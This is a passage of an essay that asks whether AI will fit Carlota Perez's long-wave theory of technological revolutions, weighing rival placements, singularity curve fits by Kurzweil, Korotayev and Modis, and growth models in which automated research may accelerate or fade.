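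Bessemer's process, which made steel cheap enough to replace brittle iron, spread in the 1860s, midway through the age of steam and railways. Steel made engines faster and more powerful, but it became the key input of a new revolution only after further inventions had lowered its cost again.

Perez concludes from these cases that a major technology arriving in the middle of a revolution either becomes part of it or is a forerunner of the next. She adds the computers of the 1950s and 1960s as another example of a forerunner.

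| Technology | Revolution under way when it appeared | Later role in Perez's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Bessemer steel | Steam and railways | Cheap input of the next revolution |
| Electricity | Steel and heavy engineering | Infrastructure and cheap input of the next revolution |
| Plastics | Oil, the car and mass production | Cheap input of the same revolution |
| Early computers | Oil, the car and mass production | Core of the next revolution |

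All the technologies in this table except plastics became central to the following revolution, so judging by Perez's own history, AI is at least as likely to start a new revolution as to be absorbed into the current one. Perez accepts that AI could lay the groundwork for breakthroughs in biotechnology, nanotechnology and other fields at the centre of a sixth revolution, and she can imagine that revolution combining AI with biotechnology and a range of new materials. She also thinks these fields could develop further within the current revolution's deployment.

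### The reply to *The Second Machine Age*

Perez worked out most of this argument before the present AI boom, in a dispute with Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who argued in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that machines had spent two centuries replacing muscle power and were now beginning to replace brain power. They placed the start of this new age in their own time, with advances in robotics and AI. To illustrate its speed, they used the story of a chessboard on which the grains of rice double with every square, so the quantities become astonishing only on the second half of the board.

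Perez (2017), in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?*, accepted that replacing brain power was a real break. She wrote that her first four revolutions could all belong to a first machine age, and that the computer revolution could be the first of a second set. But in her view, a second machine age would still contain separate revolutions, as the first had. She also thought it too early to know how important the break was, since the next revolution might be about biology or something nobody had yet identified.

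Perez disagreed mainly about the cause of the pattern. She holds that it is produced by the way people and capitalist societies behave and "not by anything intrinsic to the technologies". Managers who have succeeded with one set of methods are slow to give them up. When mass production stopped yielding productivity gains in the 1970s, its leading companies bought other firms and moved factories to countries with cheaper labour instead of reorganising around computers. Investors had no such attachment and could move their money to the newcomers. If habits like these explain the pattern, exponential progress in computing is no reason to expect a different one. Perez regarded what Brynjolfsson and McAfee took for the beginning of an age as the turning point between installation and deployment, comparable to the 1840s, the 1890s and the 1930s.

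She also argued that her scheme is more useful, because if a second machine age were just beginning, the only comparable period would be the first decades of the Industrial Revolution in England, and we could learn little from history. The scheme's usefulness is a reason to hope it is correct, but isn't evidence that it is.

Human behaviour cannot be the whole explanation either. In the interview with Lebdioui, Perez says that the industries of a revolution exhaust their possibilities at about the same time. Habits may determine how badly a society handles this exhaustion. But whether the possibilities run out depends partly on what the technologies can still do, so AI that invents things might make a difference.

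### The argument from generality

Perez's comparisons show that all technologies of AI's rank are useful everywhere, so this trait can't set AI apart, though it is a common reason for thinking that AI will escape the long-wave pattern. Steam, steel, electricity and plastics were all useful everywhere too. People who lived through the spread of each one believed that a new world was beginning, and Perez thinks they were right. Visitors to the Great Exhibition of 1851 were looking at a new economy, and so were the families who bought their first cars and refrigerators after 1945, but each of these new economies still matured.

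Perez's theory suggests that a technology's generality makes a slowdown worse. Industries that share a cheap input, an infrastructure and a body of skills grow together because each gain in one helps the others, and they are liable to run out of improvements together for the same reason. When a whole economy has reorganised itself around a few related technologies, their exhaustion causes a general crisis, as in the 1970s, whereas a narrow technology can mature with little effect outside its industry. The more widely AI spreads, the more the economy would depend on AI continuing to improve.

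A wider technology also requires more adaptation. Perez argues that the jobs lost in a revolution's most productive industries are replaced mainly by jobs in less productive activities that serve a new way of life. Between 1921 and 1970, American manufacturing employment grew far less than employment in trade, government and services, even though factories had made the post-war prosperity possible. Society has to build that way of life through housing, welfare, credit and law, and it has more to build when a technology affects every occupation.

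This strong argument defeats the claim that AI must be different because it is so widely useful, but it has little bearing on research. Plastics, like AI, have many uses, but nylon did not help chemists design the next polymer. Electricity and computers did help researchers but, like the research laboratory and hybrid corn, left the research itself to people. Perez's comparisons are therefore weak evidence about a technology that could take over the search for its own improvements.

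### Other places for AI in the sequence

Some writers who accept the long-wave framework disagree with Perez about where AI belongs. In their American Affairs essay *Will AI Generate a New Schumpeterian Growth Wave?*, Schwartz and Robinson (2024) argue that the fifth wave is already over and that AI will probably be the main general-purpose technology of the next. Cheap renewable electricity, gene editing, new materials and electric vehicles would complete the cluster, which answers Perez's objection that one technology is not enough to create a new wave.

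Their evidence is a list of the symptoms that Perez associates with maturity:

- Sales of smartphones, the typical product of the age, peaked in 2018.
- The cost of a transistor stopped falling steadily after 2014, and by 2023 a new chip factory cost about $18 billion.
- Spending on drug research rose by about 250% between 2000 and 2018, while the rate of new approvals hardly changed.
- Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft announced $191 billion of share buybacks in the year to June 2024, which suggests that they had more money than good uses for it.

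Perez blames the long delay of the golden age on speculative finance and on globalisation, which she thinks prolonged the age of mass production. Schwartz and Robinson reply that American banks have been less profitable since the 2008 crisis than before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that speculation crowded out real investment. They think investment was low because the leading companies of the computer age make their money from patents, software and brands, and need fewer factories. Perez also sees the beginnings of a golden-age lifestyle in young people who prefer experiences to possessions. Schwartz and Robinson suspect that many of them cannot afford a house or a car.

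The last item in their list, the supposedly idle cash of four companies, is now out of date. In August 2025 The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) put the data-centre spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $750 billion for that year and the next. Three of them were among the four companies in the list. Their sudden rise in investment is equally compatible with a new wave replacing an exhausted one and with an old wave that was never exhausted, so it doesn't show whether the essay or Perez is right.

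Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, also believed that the computer revolution was mature, but in 2021 he named cryptocurrency rather than AI as its most likely successor. He took the dot-com crash of 2000 as the turning point and the next two decades as the golden age, when billions of people came online and Apple, Google and Amazon reinvested enormous profits. New products such as TikTok were reaching saturation within a few years by then, which Perez describes as typical of a late stage. Perez disagrees with this timeline. In a 2019 Twitter post, she compared the present to the 1930s, with two speculative frenzies already past and the golden age still to come.

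The journalist John Battelle assumed for about ten years, like Thompson, that deployment was well advanced, but in *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* (2025) he comes to agree with Perez. He reasons that AI would have to be the next revolution if the internet were saturated. But the internet's first decades turned the world into data, and AI might now give people command of that data, which would make it the bridge from installation to deployment. He says this depends on AI delivering what its developers promise. He also uses "turning point" more loosely than Perez, who means a period of crisis and political choice, not an invention.

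These writers all use the same five revolutions, and several cite the same passages from the same book, yet they disagree by a whole phase or more about where the world economy stands. Because competent readers can apply the scheme so differently, it is not much help in deciding whether AI marks the beginning, middle or end of a revolution.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) allow that AI could bring a larger change than another technological wave. They sort AI's possible effects into three levels, all involving practically irreversible change. At the lowest level, AI would transform one domain, as nuclear weapons transformed war. At the middle level, it would affect most of life and the economy, as electricity did. At the highest level, it would change the basic measures of human progress as drastically as the agricultural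 and industrial revolutions did.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite Perez's revolutions, most of which belong to the middle level of their classification. They treat the Industrial Revolution as a change in how growth itself works, after which incomes kept rising as they never had before. The later waves took place within this new pattern of growth. An AI transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution could change the process that produces Perez's revolutions, so it would not simply be the sixth on her list.

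They agree with Perez that past changes on this scale came from clusters of inventions rather than single ones. But they doubt that AI is a single technology, and describe it as an underlying method that yields a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robots that learn. One route they consider to the top level is automating substantial parts of science. They present this as plausible rather than likely, and do not work out whether growth would later slow down. A new series of waves might follow a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, which is roughly what Perez conceded to Brynjolfsson and McAfee.

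### What the classification leaves open

Dependence on older technologies is a poor test of whether something begins a new revolution. Electricity needed steel, but microprocessors need electricity, and electricity networks were an infrastructure of the fourth revolution, the age of oil and the car. If dependence were the test, the computer would belong to that revolution too. Perez treats the computer age as separate because it brought its own cheap input and infrastructure, which matter more in her scheme than dependence does.

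AI is a borderline case under these criteria. One could argue that it begins a sixth revolution, with cheap machine reasoning as the new input and giant data centres, along with the power stations that supply them, as the new infrastructure. Perez could reasonably object that a data centre is a building full of microprocessors connected to the internet. The question could stay open for years without much harm, because neither answer settles whether the slowdown will come.

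Perez could be right that AI belongs to the fifth revolution by origin, and the long-wave pattern could still fail. This would happen if AI found better chips, cheaper materials and new products as quickly as the old ones lost their potential, because the fifth revolution would then not exhaust itself on the technical side. AI could also open a sixth revolution that still saturated its markets and slowed down after fifty years, which would fit the pattern. Schwartz and Robinson expect something like this, since they argue that every wave decays from within.

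Whether AI ends the pattern depends on what it does to the causes of maturity. Perez addresses this only very briefly. In the interview published in October 2025, she calls AI the "latest addition" to the information revolution and hopes that societies will recognise the exhaustion of a revolution "when it inevitably occurs". Two months earlier she had told John Thornhill, who wrote the article in The Irish Times, that she had never seen a golden age without a crash first. Thornhill, rather than Perez, mentions that AI is speeding up work in biotechnology, robotics and materials, and he draws no conclusion from this about maturity.

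Since then, she does not seem to have addressed AI that does research. As of August 2026, the *Articles and Blogs* page of Carlota Perez's website listed nothing about AI more recent than the 2024 essay, and the interview with Lebdioui was the latest on its *Interviews and Podcasts* page. No title on either page refers to automated research. She came closest when she remarked that AI could prepare the ground for a sixth revolution, but there she treats AI's discoveries as material for the next wave, not as a way of prolonging this one.

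### What would count against the scheme

Perez expects the revolution to reach maturity but sets no date for it. Her estimates of how long the phases last are also flexible. In an earlier part of her reply to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, on her project's website, The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions (2017), she gave installation 20 to 30 years "or more", the turning point two to thirteen years "or more", and deployment another two decades or so.

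The fifth revolution already fits these estimates poorly. Perez and Murray Leach date the start of its turning point to 2000. The four earlier turning points lasted between two and fourteen years, and this one has lasted 26. Perez told Lebdioui that both the installation period and the turning point were the longest so far. If deployment began tomorrow and took 20 years, the fifth revolution would be about 75 years old by the end, while the longest gap between the starts of earlier revolutions is 63 years. Perez's terms are also somewhat inconsistent, since the 2024 essay describes the computer revolution as still in the middle of its diffusion and later refers to its "maturity".

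People have been waiting a long time for the golden age in Carlota Perez's theory. In March 2002 the economist Brian Arthur, applying the theory, wrote that the golden age had "yet to come", a line still quoted on the *In the Press* page of Perez's website. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive who met Perez in 2005, has asked her from time to time when deployment would begin. According to his December 2025 account, she has consistently answered that the necessary financial corrections had not yet taken place, despite the crashes of 2000 and 2008.

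In Reaction Wheel's *The Deployment Age* (2015), Jerry Neumann, an admirer of Perez's theory, wrote that successfully predicting the next ten years would do much to prove its power. He thought the transition to deployment was then under way. Almost exactly ten years later, Perez was still describing the golden age as a possibility. The theory failed Neumann's test, but arguably he was testing his own reading of it, since Perez has always said that deployment depends on politics.

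Perez explained the delay only after it occurred. In a 2022 article summarised on her website, she gives six reasons. Three concern the nature of the computer revolution and three its circumstances, chiefly the rise of China and a financial system cut off from production. All six may be correct, but they make the theory harder to test, because a future delay could also be explained after the fact.

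A few of Perez's claims are specific enough to be proven wrong. One is that a golden age follows a crash. In November 2025, Thompson described the AI boom as a bubble of the kind Perez studies, but he changed his mind in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), arguing that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and check their own work, had created enough real demand to justify the spending. If he is right and the boom leads to decades of widely shared growth without a collapse, it will be the first counterexample to her claim. Perez also wrote in 2017 that golden ages come "if – and only if" governments adopt bold and effective policies. Broad prosperity without such policies would contradict this.

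Neither of these results would show that AI had ended the long waves, since a revolution could skip its crash and still mature. Perez (2021) makes a more relevant third claim in *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead*, that new revolutions come together only when the previous one is exhausted. If AI produced a full-scale revolution in biotechnology and materials while the computer industry was still growing strongly, this claim would be false, and the expectation of a slowdown between revolutions might be false too.

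Even then, Perez could keep her scheme by counting the new industries as a fourth chapter of the computer revolution. She has already added the internet and AI to a revolution that began with the microprocessor, and she says that AI, biotechnology and new materials may evolve together within its golden age. Without a rule for when a chapter becomes a revolution, she could describe an economy in which AI kept opening new fields and growth never slowed as a fifth revolution with many chapters. To rule that out, she would have to say in advance how long the computer industries can keep raising productivity and finding new markets before her claim that they must mature counts as wrong.

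## Historical growth curves and the singularity

Unlike Perez, some writers have tried to predict when growth will speed up or slow down by fitting a formula to a long record of output, population or inventions and extending the curve. Some of these formulas go to infinity at a point in the twenty-first century. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word for a moment around 2045 when he predicts machine intelligence will irreversibly change human life. But several researchers who study long waves and S-curves have concluded from much the same records that change is about to slow down.

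### Waves that get shorter

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil accepts that a technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. He argues that another technology then takes over, and that the replacements come ever faster because people use each generation of technology to build the next. Long waves could still occur under this account, with each one maturing, as Perez says, but sooner than the last, while overall technological progress accelerated.

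Suppose the first wave lasts 60 years and each later wave lasts three quarters as long as the one before. The second then lasts 45 years and the third about 34. Infinitely many waves fit into 240 years, because 60 + 45 + 33.75 + … = 60/(1 − 3/4) = 240.

| Wave | Length in years | Years left when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60 | 180 |
| 2nd | 45 | 135 |
| 3rd | 33.8 | 101 |
| 4th | 25.3 | 76 |
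| 5th | 19.0 | 57 |
| 10th | 4.5 | 14 |
| 20th | 0.25 (three months) | 0.8 |

Each wave lasts a quarter of the remaining time, so the number of waves per year is 4 divided by the years remaining, which is the formula of a hyperbola.

Shorter waves raise the growth rate only if each multiplies the economy by roughly as much as the last, and Kurzweil's argument depends on their doing so. An economy growing at 2% a year becomes 3.3 times as large in 60 years. If the next wave also multiplies it by 3.3, but in 45 years, growth rises to about 2.7% a year. If the next wave multiplies it by only 2.4 in those 45 years, growth stays at 2% even though the wave is shorter.

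Perez's first four dates roughly fit this series. The gaps between them are 58, 46 and 33 years, so each gap is about three quarters of the previous one. Extending that pattern from 1908 would put the next revolution around 1933 and the end of the series around 2007. The next revolution in fact began with the microprocessor in 1971, after a gap of 63 years, the longest in her dates.

Public institutions usually lag by 20 to 30 years, so the fifth wave in the table would end before they caught up with it. For the series to continue beyond that point, institutions would have to adapt much faster too, or growth would have to stop depending on them.

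Energy use offers a weaker sign that waves are shortening. In *A Hard-Science Approach to Kondratieff's Economic Cycle* (2024), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis compared American energy consumption since 1850 with an S-shaped trend. He found that consumption had swung up to 20% above and below the trend in a 56-year rhythm, but that the swings had become smaller and shorter since about 1990. He found similar rhythms in records as varied as homicides, bank failures and hurricanes. On average, though, a regular cycle explains only a third of the variation in his series, and he shows that random numbers can match a cycle nearly as well. Modis concedes that critics can still deny that the cycle exists.

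He also reports the physicist Simon van der Meer's suggestion that the cycle might reflect how long a person actively influences the world. If generational turnover determines the length of the waves, faster invention would not shorten them.

### One industrial growth mode

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with a few long periods of steady exponential growth rather than a series of shrinking waves. Abrupt jumps to a faster rate separate the periods.

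| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The figure for industry is the pace Hanson's model gives once industry completely dominates the world economy. Actual world output takes more than 20 years to double. If another jump in the growth rate of similar size followed, output would double about every two weeks. Hanson thinks machines that can replace most human workers are the most likely cause of such a jump.

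Every long wave since the 1770s falls within the industrial mode. The cycle that Korotayev and Tsirel found moves world growth by about half a percentage point, while a change of mode multiplies the growth rate by more than a hundred. Long-wave theory could therefore be right about the past 250 years and still be of no use after the next change of mode. The new mode might have waves of its own, but they would have to be much shorter if they spanned the same amount of growth. The economy now doubles about twice in a 50-year wave, and in the new mode two doublings would take a month. Nobody could build a power station or change a school system in a month, so waves like Perez's, which depend on people giving up old habits, would be unlikely to survive.

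The evidence for another jump is slight, since there have been only two, and the output figures for most of the two million years are guesses based on population. Hanson's curve also gives no reason to expect the jump now rather than in several centuries, so the case for a jump now has to rest on what AI can do.

### A hyperbola through the history of life

Kurzweil illustrated his argument with charts showing that milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology become more frequent towards the present. One chart uses Modis's list of 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. Kurzweil called the pattern exponential, but Korotayev showed in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) that it is hyperbolic. He repeats the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025).

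Korotayev turned each gap between milestones into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones a year, and fitted a curve:

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in Roman times and one per century around 1829. By his measure, it accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate, compared with 28% for an exponential curve. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had independently compiled a similar list from entirely different sources. Applying the same method to Panov's list gives almost the same formula, with a singularity in 2027.

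Korotayev says he has "lots of complaints" about how both men chose, described and dated their milestones. He began to take the lists seriously only when he saw how closely the two formulas agreed.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. A formula with a 2 in the numerator implies that each gap is about half of the time remaining, but in the part of Modis's list before modern humans, the actual share ranges from about a third to three quarters. Anyone who remembers recent events in more detail than distant ones would produce a list like this, whichever books they consulted. Modis has only one entry between two billion and 430 million years ago, but three for the twentieth century.

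The good fit is also partly built into the method. The time remaining at any milestone is the sum of all the later gaps, including the one the formula predicts, so the two must shrink together. Over a range from billions of years down to decades, almost any list that gets steadily denser towards the present would fit well. The predicted singularity also tends to fall near the date the list was made. Panov's calculation, published in 2004 and 2005, gave 2004. The historian Henry Adams, who tried something similar in 1909, got 1921 from one version and 2025 from another.

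World population is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on someone's choice of what to count. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that population since the time of Christ had followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Korotayev uses a rounded version, 215,000/(2027 − t), which gives the population in millions in year t. The formula gives 3.8 billion for 1970, close to the actual 3.7 billion, but 17.9 billion for 2015, when there were 7.4 billion people. Population growth did accelerate, but the acceleration ended half a century before the date when the formula reaches infinity.

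### The singularity as a turning point

Korotayev therefore takes a singularity date to mean that the old pattern must break down by then, and he expects slower change over the long term afterwards. His example is population, whose growth began to fall behind the hyperbola in the early 1970s and now follows something closer to an S-curve. He thinks technology and world output left their accelerating paths at about the same time, with 1973 as the turning point. Panov and Modis, who compiled the two lists of milestones, also came to expect a slowdown.

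Recent history gives this reading some support. Modis dates the internet to about 1995, and Korotayev's formula would have put the next milestone around 2012. The next one in Modis's latest list is AI, which came about ten years late if dated to the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Taken literally, the formula also requires a change on this scale every two years in 2025 and every year by 2027. But this test, too, relies on Modis's choice of milestones.

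The comparison with population could lead to the opposite conclusion if AI takes over invention. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, attribute the past acceleration to a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. If higher output paid for more chips, and the chips did the work of more researchers, the loop could restart without population growth, and Korotayev's turning point would be a temporary interruption of the acceleration.

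Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) give AI a central role in a Russian article whose title means *The World Is on the Threshold of the Era of Technological Singularity*. They put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 "close to one" because these years coincide with the dates of the singularity in the historical curves. They expect an unsettled period of 15 to 20 years in which human evolution could take different paths, and they hope that a partnership between people and AI will keep it on a progressive path. This leaves the future more open than Korotayev's forecast of a lasting slowdown.

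Matching dates are a poor argument for near certainty. In his re-analysis from the same year, Korotayev warns readers not to take the closeness of the singular dates "too seriously" and attributes much of it to coincidence. The recent progress of AI systems is a much better reason to expect human-level AI soon, and it doesn't depend on the hyperbola.

### Grinin's cycles and the sixth wave

Grinin and colleagues limit their list to technology since 38,000 BC. They divide this time into four "production principles", each with six phases, and find that each phase takes up a similar share of all four principles. The first phase, for example, takes up 28 to 33% of each.

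| Production principle | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 38,000–8000 BC | 30,000 years |
| Crafts and farming | 8000 BC–AD 1430 | about 9,400 years |
| Trade and industry | 1430–1955 | 525 years |
| Science and self-regulating systems | 1955–2090 (forecast) | 135 years |

They measure the speed of technological change by how often one phase gives way to the next and fit the curve y = C/(t0 − t), where y is this speed, t0 is the singular date and C is a constant. They report an R² of 0.99 in their summary and 0.98 for the individual fits, where 1 is a perfect fit. The objection to Korotayev's R² applies here too, since the phases are a matter of judgment and most of them shorten towards the present.

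Extrapolating from the observed phases puts the singularity in 2018. When Grinin and colleagues add the phases they expect up to 2080, the date moves to 2106. They forecast those phases from the proportions of the earlier cycles, so the good fit of the longer series partly reflects their assumption that the pattern will continue. The observed phases have not always become shorter, either. The first farming phase lasted 2,700 years, compared with 1,500 for the last hunting phase, before the shortening resumed. The shortening stopped again in the twentieth century, as it did in Perez's dates. The last industrial phase lasted 26 years and the next one 40, and Grinin and colleagues expect the present one to last 35.

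They forecast that technological change will stay relatively slow until the mid-2030s, then speed up, led by medicine, before slowing again towards 2100. An ageing population at first increases demand for new treatments and for machines to replace missing workers. Later, ageing holds progress back because older people want fewer new things and the population stops growing. Since AI could make up for a shortage of inventors but not of buyers, this slowdown could happen even if research were fully automated. The first part of the forecast already looks too cautious, because AI began advancing rapidly about ten years before the predicted acceleration.

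By the usual count, the next upswing begins the sixth Kondratiev wave. Leonid Grinin and his co-authors do not say in this article whether a seventh will follow, but they make one seem unlikely, since they find it hard to predict any new acceleration in at least the first half of the twenty-second century. Modis mentions an earlier article by Russian researchers that raised the possibility that long waves would end because of globalisation, not AI.

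### Early S-curves

Modis compiled the list behind Kurzweil's chart but rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long, and that every apparent exponential is the beginning of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that growth will slow too late to matter. Modis therefore asks how far along an S-curve has to be before the slowdown is visible.

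| Share of the ceiling reached | How far the exponential is above the S-curve |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 13% | 15% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

He considers a 15% difference between an exponential and an S-curve unmistakable, so the two can be told apart once the S-curve reaches about 13% of its ceiling. He also argues that a trend rarely has a serious effect on society before it reaches about 7 to 10% of its ceiling. He concludes from American oil production, Moore's law and world population that a trend that has begun to transform society can grow at most another fourteenfold, too little for a singularity.

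Even so, a limit of this kind leaves room for a great deal of growth. Modis's rule gives the ceiling but not how long the rise takes, which matters just as much. If AI made the world economy fourteen times as large in twenty years, its path might well be an S-curve, but people living through it would not think long-wave theory had described it well.

The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate early. When Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ, he put the possible error in the ceiling at up to 75%, even though the curve was already about a quarter complete. Anyone measuring AI's effect on the economy today would have far fewer years of data and might be much nearer the start of the curve.

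In Modis's model, waves that keep getting shorter would mean that growth is nearly finished. A large S-curve often consists of a chain of smaller ones, and he models these as longest in the middle of the large curve and shorter towards both ends. By the time the waves have shortened to 30% of the longest, the large curve has reached 87% of its ceiling. Kurzweil would see the same shortening as a sign of acceleration. To decide between them, one has to measure how much growth each wave brings, because late waves bring less and less in Modis's model, and Kurzweil's view requires that they don't.

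Modis published forecasts that people can now check, and his record is mixed. In the late 1980s he correctly predicted that AIDS would level off at just over 2% of American deaths, when others feared a runaway epidemic. His later forecasts were often too low:

- He expected internet use to level off at 72% of Americans, 67% of people in the European Union and 33% elsewhere, and to pause for about a decade. More than nine in ten Americans now use it, and more than two thirds of the world's people.
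- He expected the growth of American output to slow progressively from 2013. It averaged about 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, up from about 1.8% in the twelve years before.
- He took the shrinking intervals between versions of Microsoft Windows as a sign that the technology was at least two-thirds exhausted. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than any version before it.

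Modis knew that poorer countries would eventually adopt the internet, but he treated their adoption as a separate, later curve. His mistake shows how hard it is to tell whether growth has reached its ceiling or only paused. Long-wave theorists face the same difficulty whenever they declare a revolution mature.

He also argues that societies rein in dangerous trends without planning to. Annual American road deaths, for example, stayed near 24 per 100,000 people for some sixty years from the mid-1920s, while the number of cars grew enormously. A public that turned against AI could slow its spread in a similar way, but that limit would be political, and the technology might still have plenty of potential left.

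In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) adds AI to his scheme, listing 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and ranking AI, the latest, level with the internet. The complexity that each milestone adds to human life then follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks about now. He expects the next milestone around 2050–2052 and expects it to add less complexity than AI. However, the ranking of AI is an input to his calculation, not a result. If AI turned out to matter as much as farming did, the peak could lie well in the future. The curve therefore can't be used to determine whether AI will break the pattern.

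### Three waves of AI research

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) counted the notable AI systems built between 1950 and 2023 and fitted the running total with a sum of three S-curves, one for each period of enthusiasm about AI.

| Wave | Fastest growth | Systems added in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1957 | 15 |
| 2nd | 1993 | 63 |
| 3rd (deep learning) | 2024 | 1,665 (estimated) |

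The sum fits much better than an exponential curve, but it also has many more adjustable parameters. A count of AI research papers from 2008 to 2023 likewise puts the fastest growth around 2024. Jin and colleagues conclude that no singularity is near and that the present wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough.

Kurzweil could use the same table to support his argument. The waves are 36 and then 31 years apart, and each is several times larger than the last, so the total has accelerated even though each wave follows an S-curve and levels off. Jin and colleagues expect a fourth wave to begin quietly as the third runs out, much as Perez expects new technological revolutions to begin.

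The count also weights all notable systems equally, regardless of their abilities. A field could produce fewer new systems each year while the best ones improved faster than ever. Even if the number of new systems peaked in 2024, their abilities kept improving. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Systems from 2023, the last year in the data, could do neither.

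But this progress does not refute the forecast. On the fitted curve, new systems would still be appearing at more than 90% of the peak rate in late 2026, and the rate would not halve until about 2032. Jin and colleagues also make an exception for a fundamental breakthrough, which makes their forecast harder to refute. They regard large language models as an extension of deep learning, but they give no rule for recognising a new wave. If AI is still improving quickly in 2040, they could say that a fourth wave had begun, just as Perez could count that progress as a further part of the computer revolution.

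## A growth model in which automated research leads to explosive growth

Fitted curves explain little about why growth would speed up or slow down. Growth economists instead model the cause with a formula that relates research effort to technological progress. Depending on the ratio of two numbers in the formula, automated research leads either to a boom that fades, as in long-wave theory, or to growth that keeps accelerating.

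### The idea production function

Economists call the formula the idea production function. Charles Jones introduced this version in 1995 (a constant for the productivity of each researcher is left out here):

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per unit of time. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and allows for duplicated work. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; below 1, some of them repeat what others are doing. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

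growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produce ever slower growth, because A keeps rising while R stays the same. This is how the formula represents a maturing technology. Steady growth requires research effort to keep increasing, and the growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of R. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is also the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

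*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses data from Bloom and colleagues to put r at about one third for the American economy as a whole. Research effort that grows by 4.5% a year, roughly the American average since the 1930s, would then raise technology by 1.5% a year. As long as people do the research, technology grows at r times the growth rate of research effort, so progress slows once the number of researchers stops growing.

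### When research improves its own researchers

Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips, and let A measure how much research it does per chip. Each time A doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Research effort therefore rises in proportion to A, and with suitable units R = A. The growth rate becomes:

growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Each advance makes the next one harder to find, but it also adds researchers. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty, and growth accelerates. If r is 1, A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, growth slows. In all three cases, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

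Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, then β is 0.83 and each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. If r is 0.7, then β is 1.43 and each doubling takes about 35% longer.

| Doubling | A afterwards | r = 1.2: length (total time) | r = 0.7: length (total time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 12 months (1 year) | 12 months (1 year) |
| 2nd | 4 | 10.7 months (1.9 years) | 16.2 months (2.3 years) |
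| 5th | 32 | 7.6 months (4.0 years) | 3.3 years (9.9 years) |
| 10th | 1,024 | 4.2 months (6.3 years) | 14.5 years (53 years) |
| 20th | about 1 million | 1.3 months (8.3 years) | about 280 years (about 1,100 years) |

At r = 1.2, the infinite series of doublings takes about nine years in total, at which point the formula makes A infinite. At r = 0.7, A booms at first, but growth falls from 100% a year to about 5% by the tenth doubling. A still has no ceiling, but anyone living through this would see a technology maturing much as Perez describes. The first ten doublings take about as long as a typical long wave, but this is a coincidence. If the first doubling took two years instead of one, the ten would take more than a century.

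The answer depends heavily on which technology AI is improving. For computer chips, Trammell and Korinek calculate an r of about 5, assuming that the industry owed little to inventions made elsewhere. This r corresponds to the 14% of extra research effort that each doubling of chip density has required. Chipmakers had to hire more engineers to supply that effort, whereas AI researchers running on the chips would get 100% more capacity from each doubling. For technology in general, r is one third, and automated research would fade much faster than in the table. Published estimates of r for AI software range from below 1 to above 1.

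### From Good's machine to growth models

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the basic idea in 1965. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recounts how the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff quantified this idea twenty years later. In Solomonoff's example, AI takes over the research behind Moore's law, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole series of doublings takes four years. This is the formula with β = 0, in which ideas never become harder to find.

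Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, brought the question into mainstream growth theory. They model AI as the latest stage of an automation process that is more than two hundred years old and includes electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors, which Perez assigns to separate revolutions. They find that if AI automates research, growth can rise or even become infinite in finite time, but only under certain conditions.

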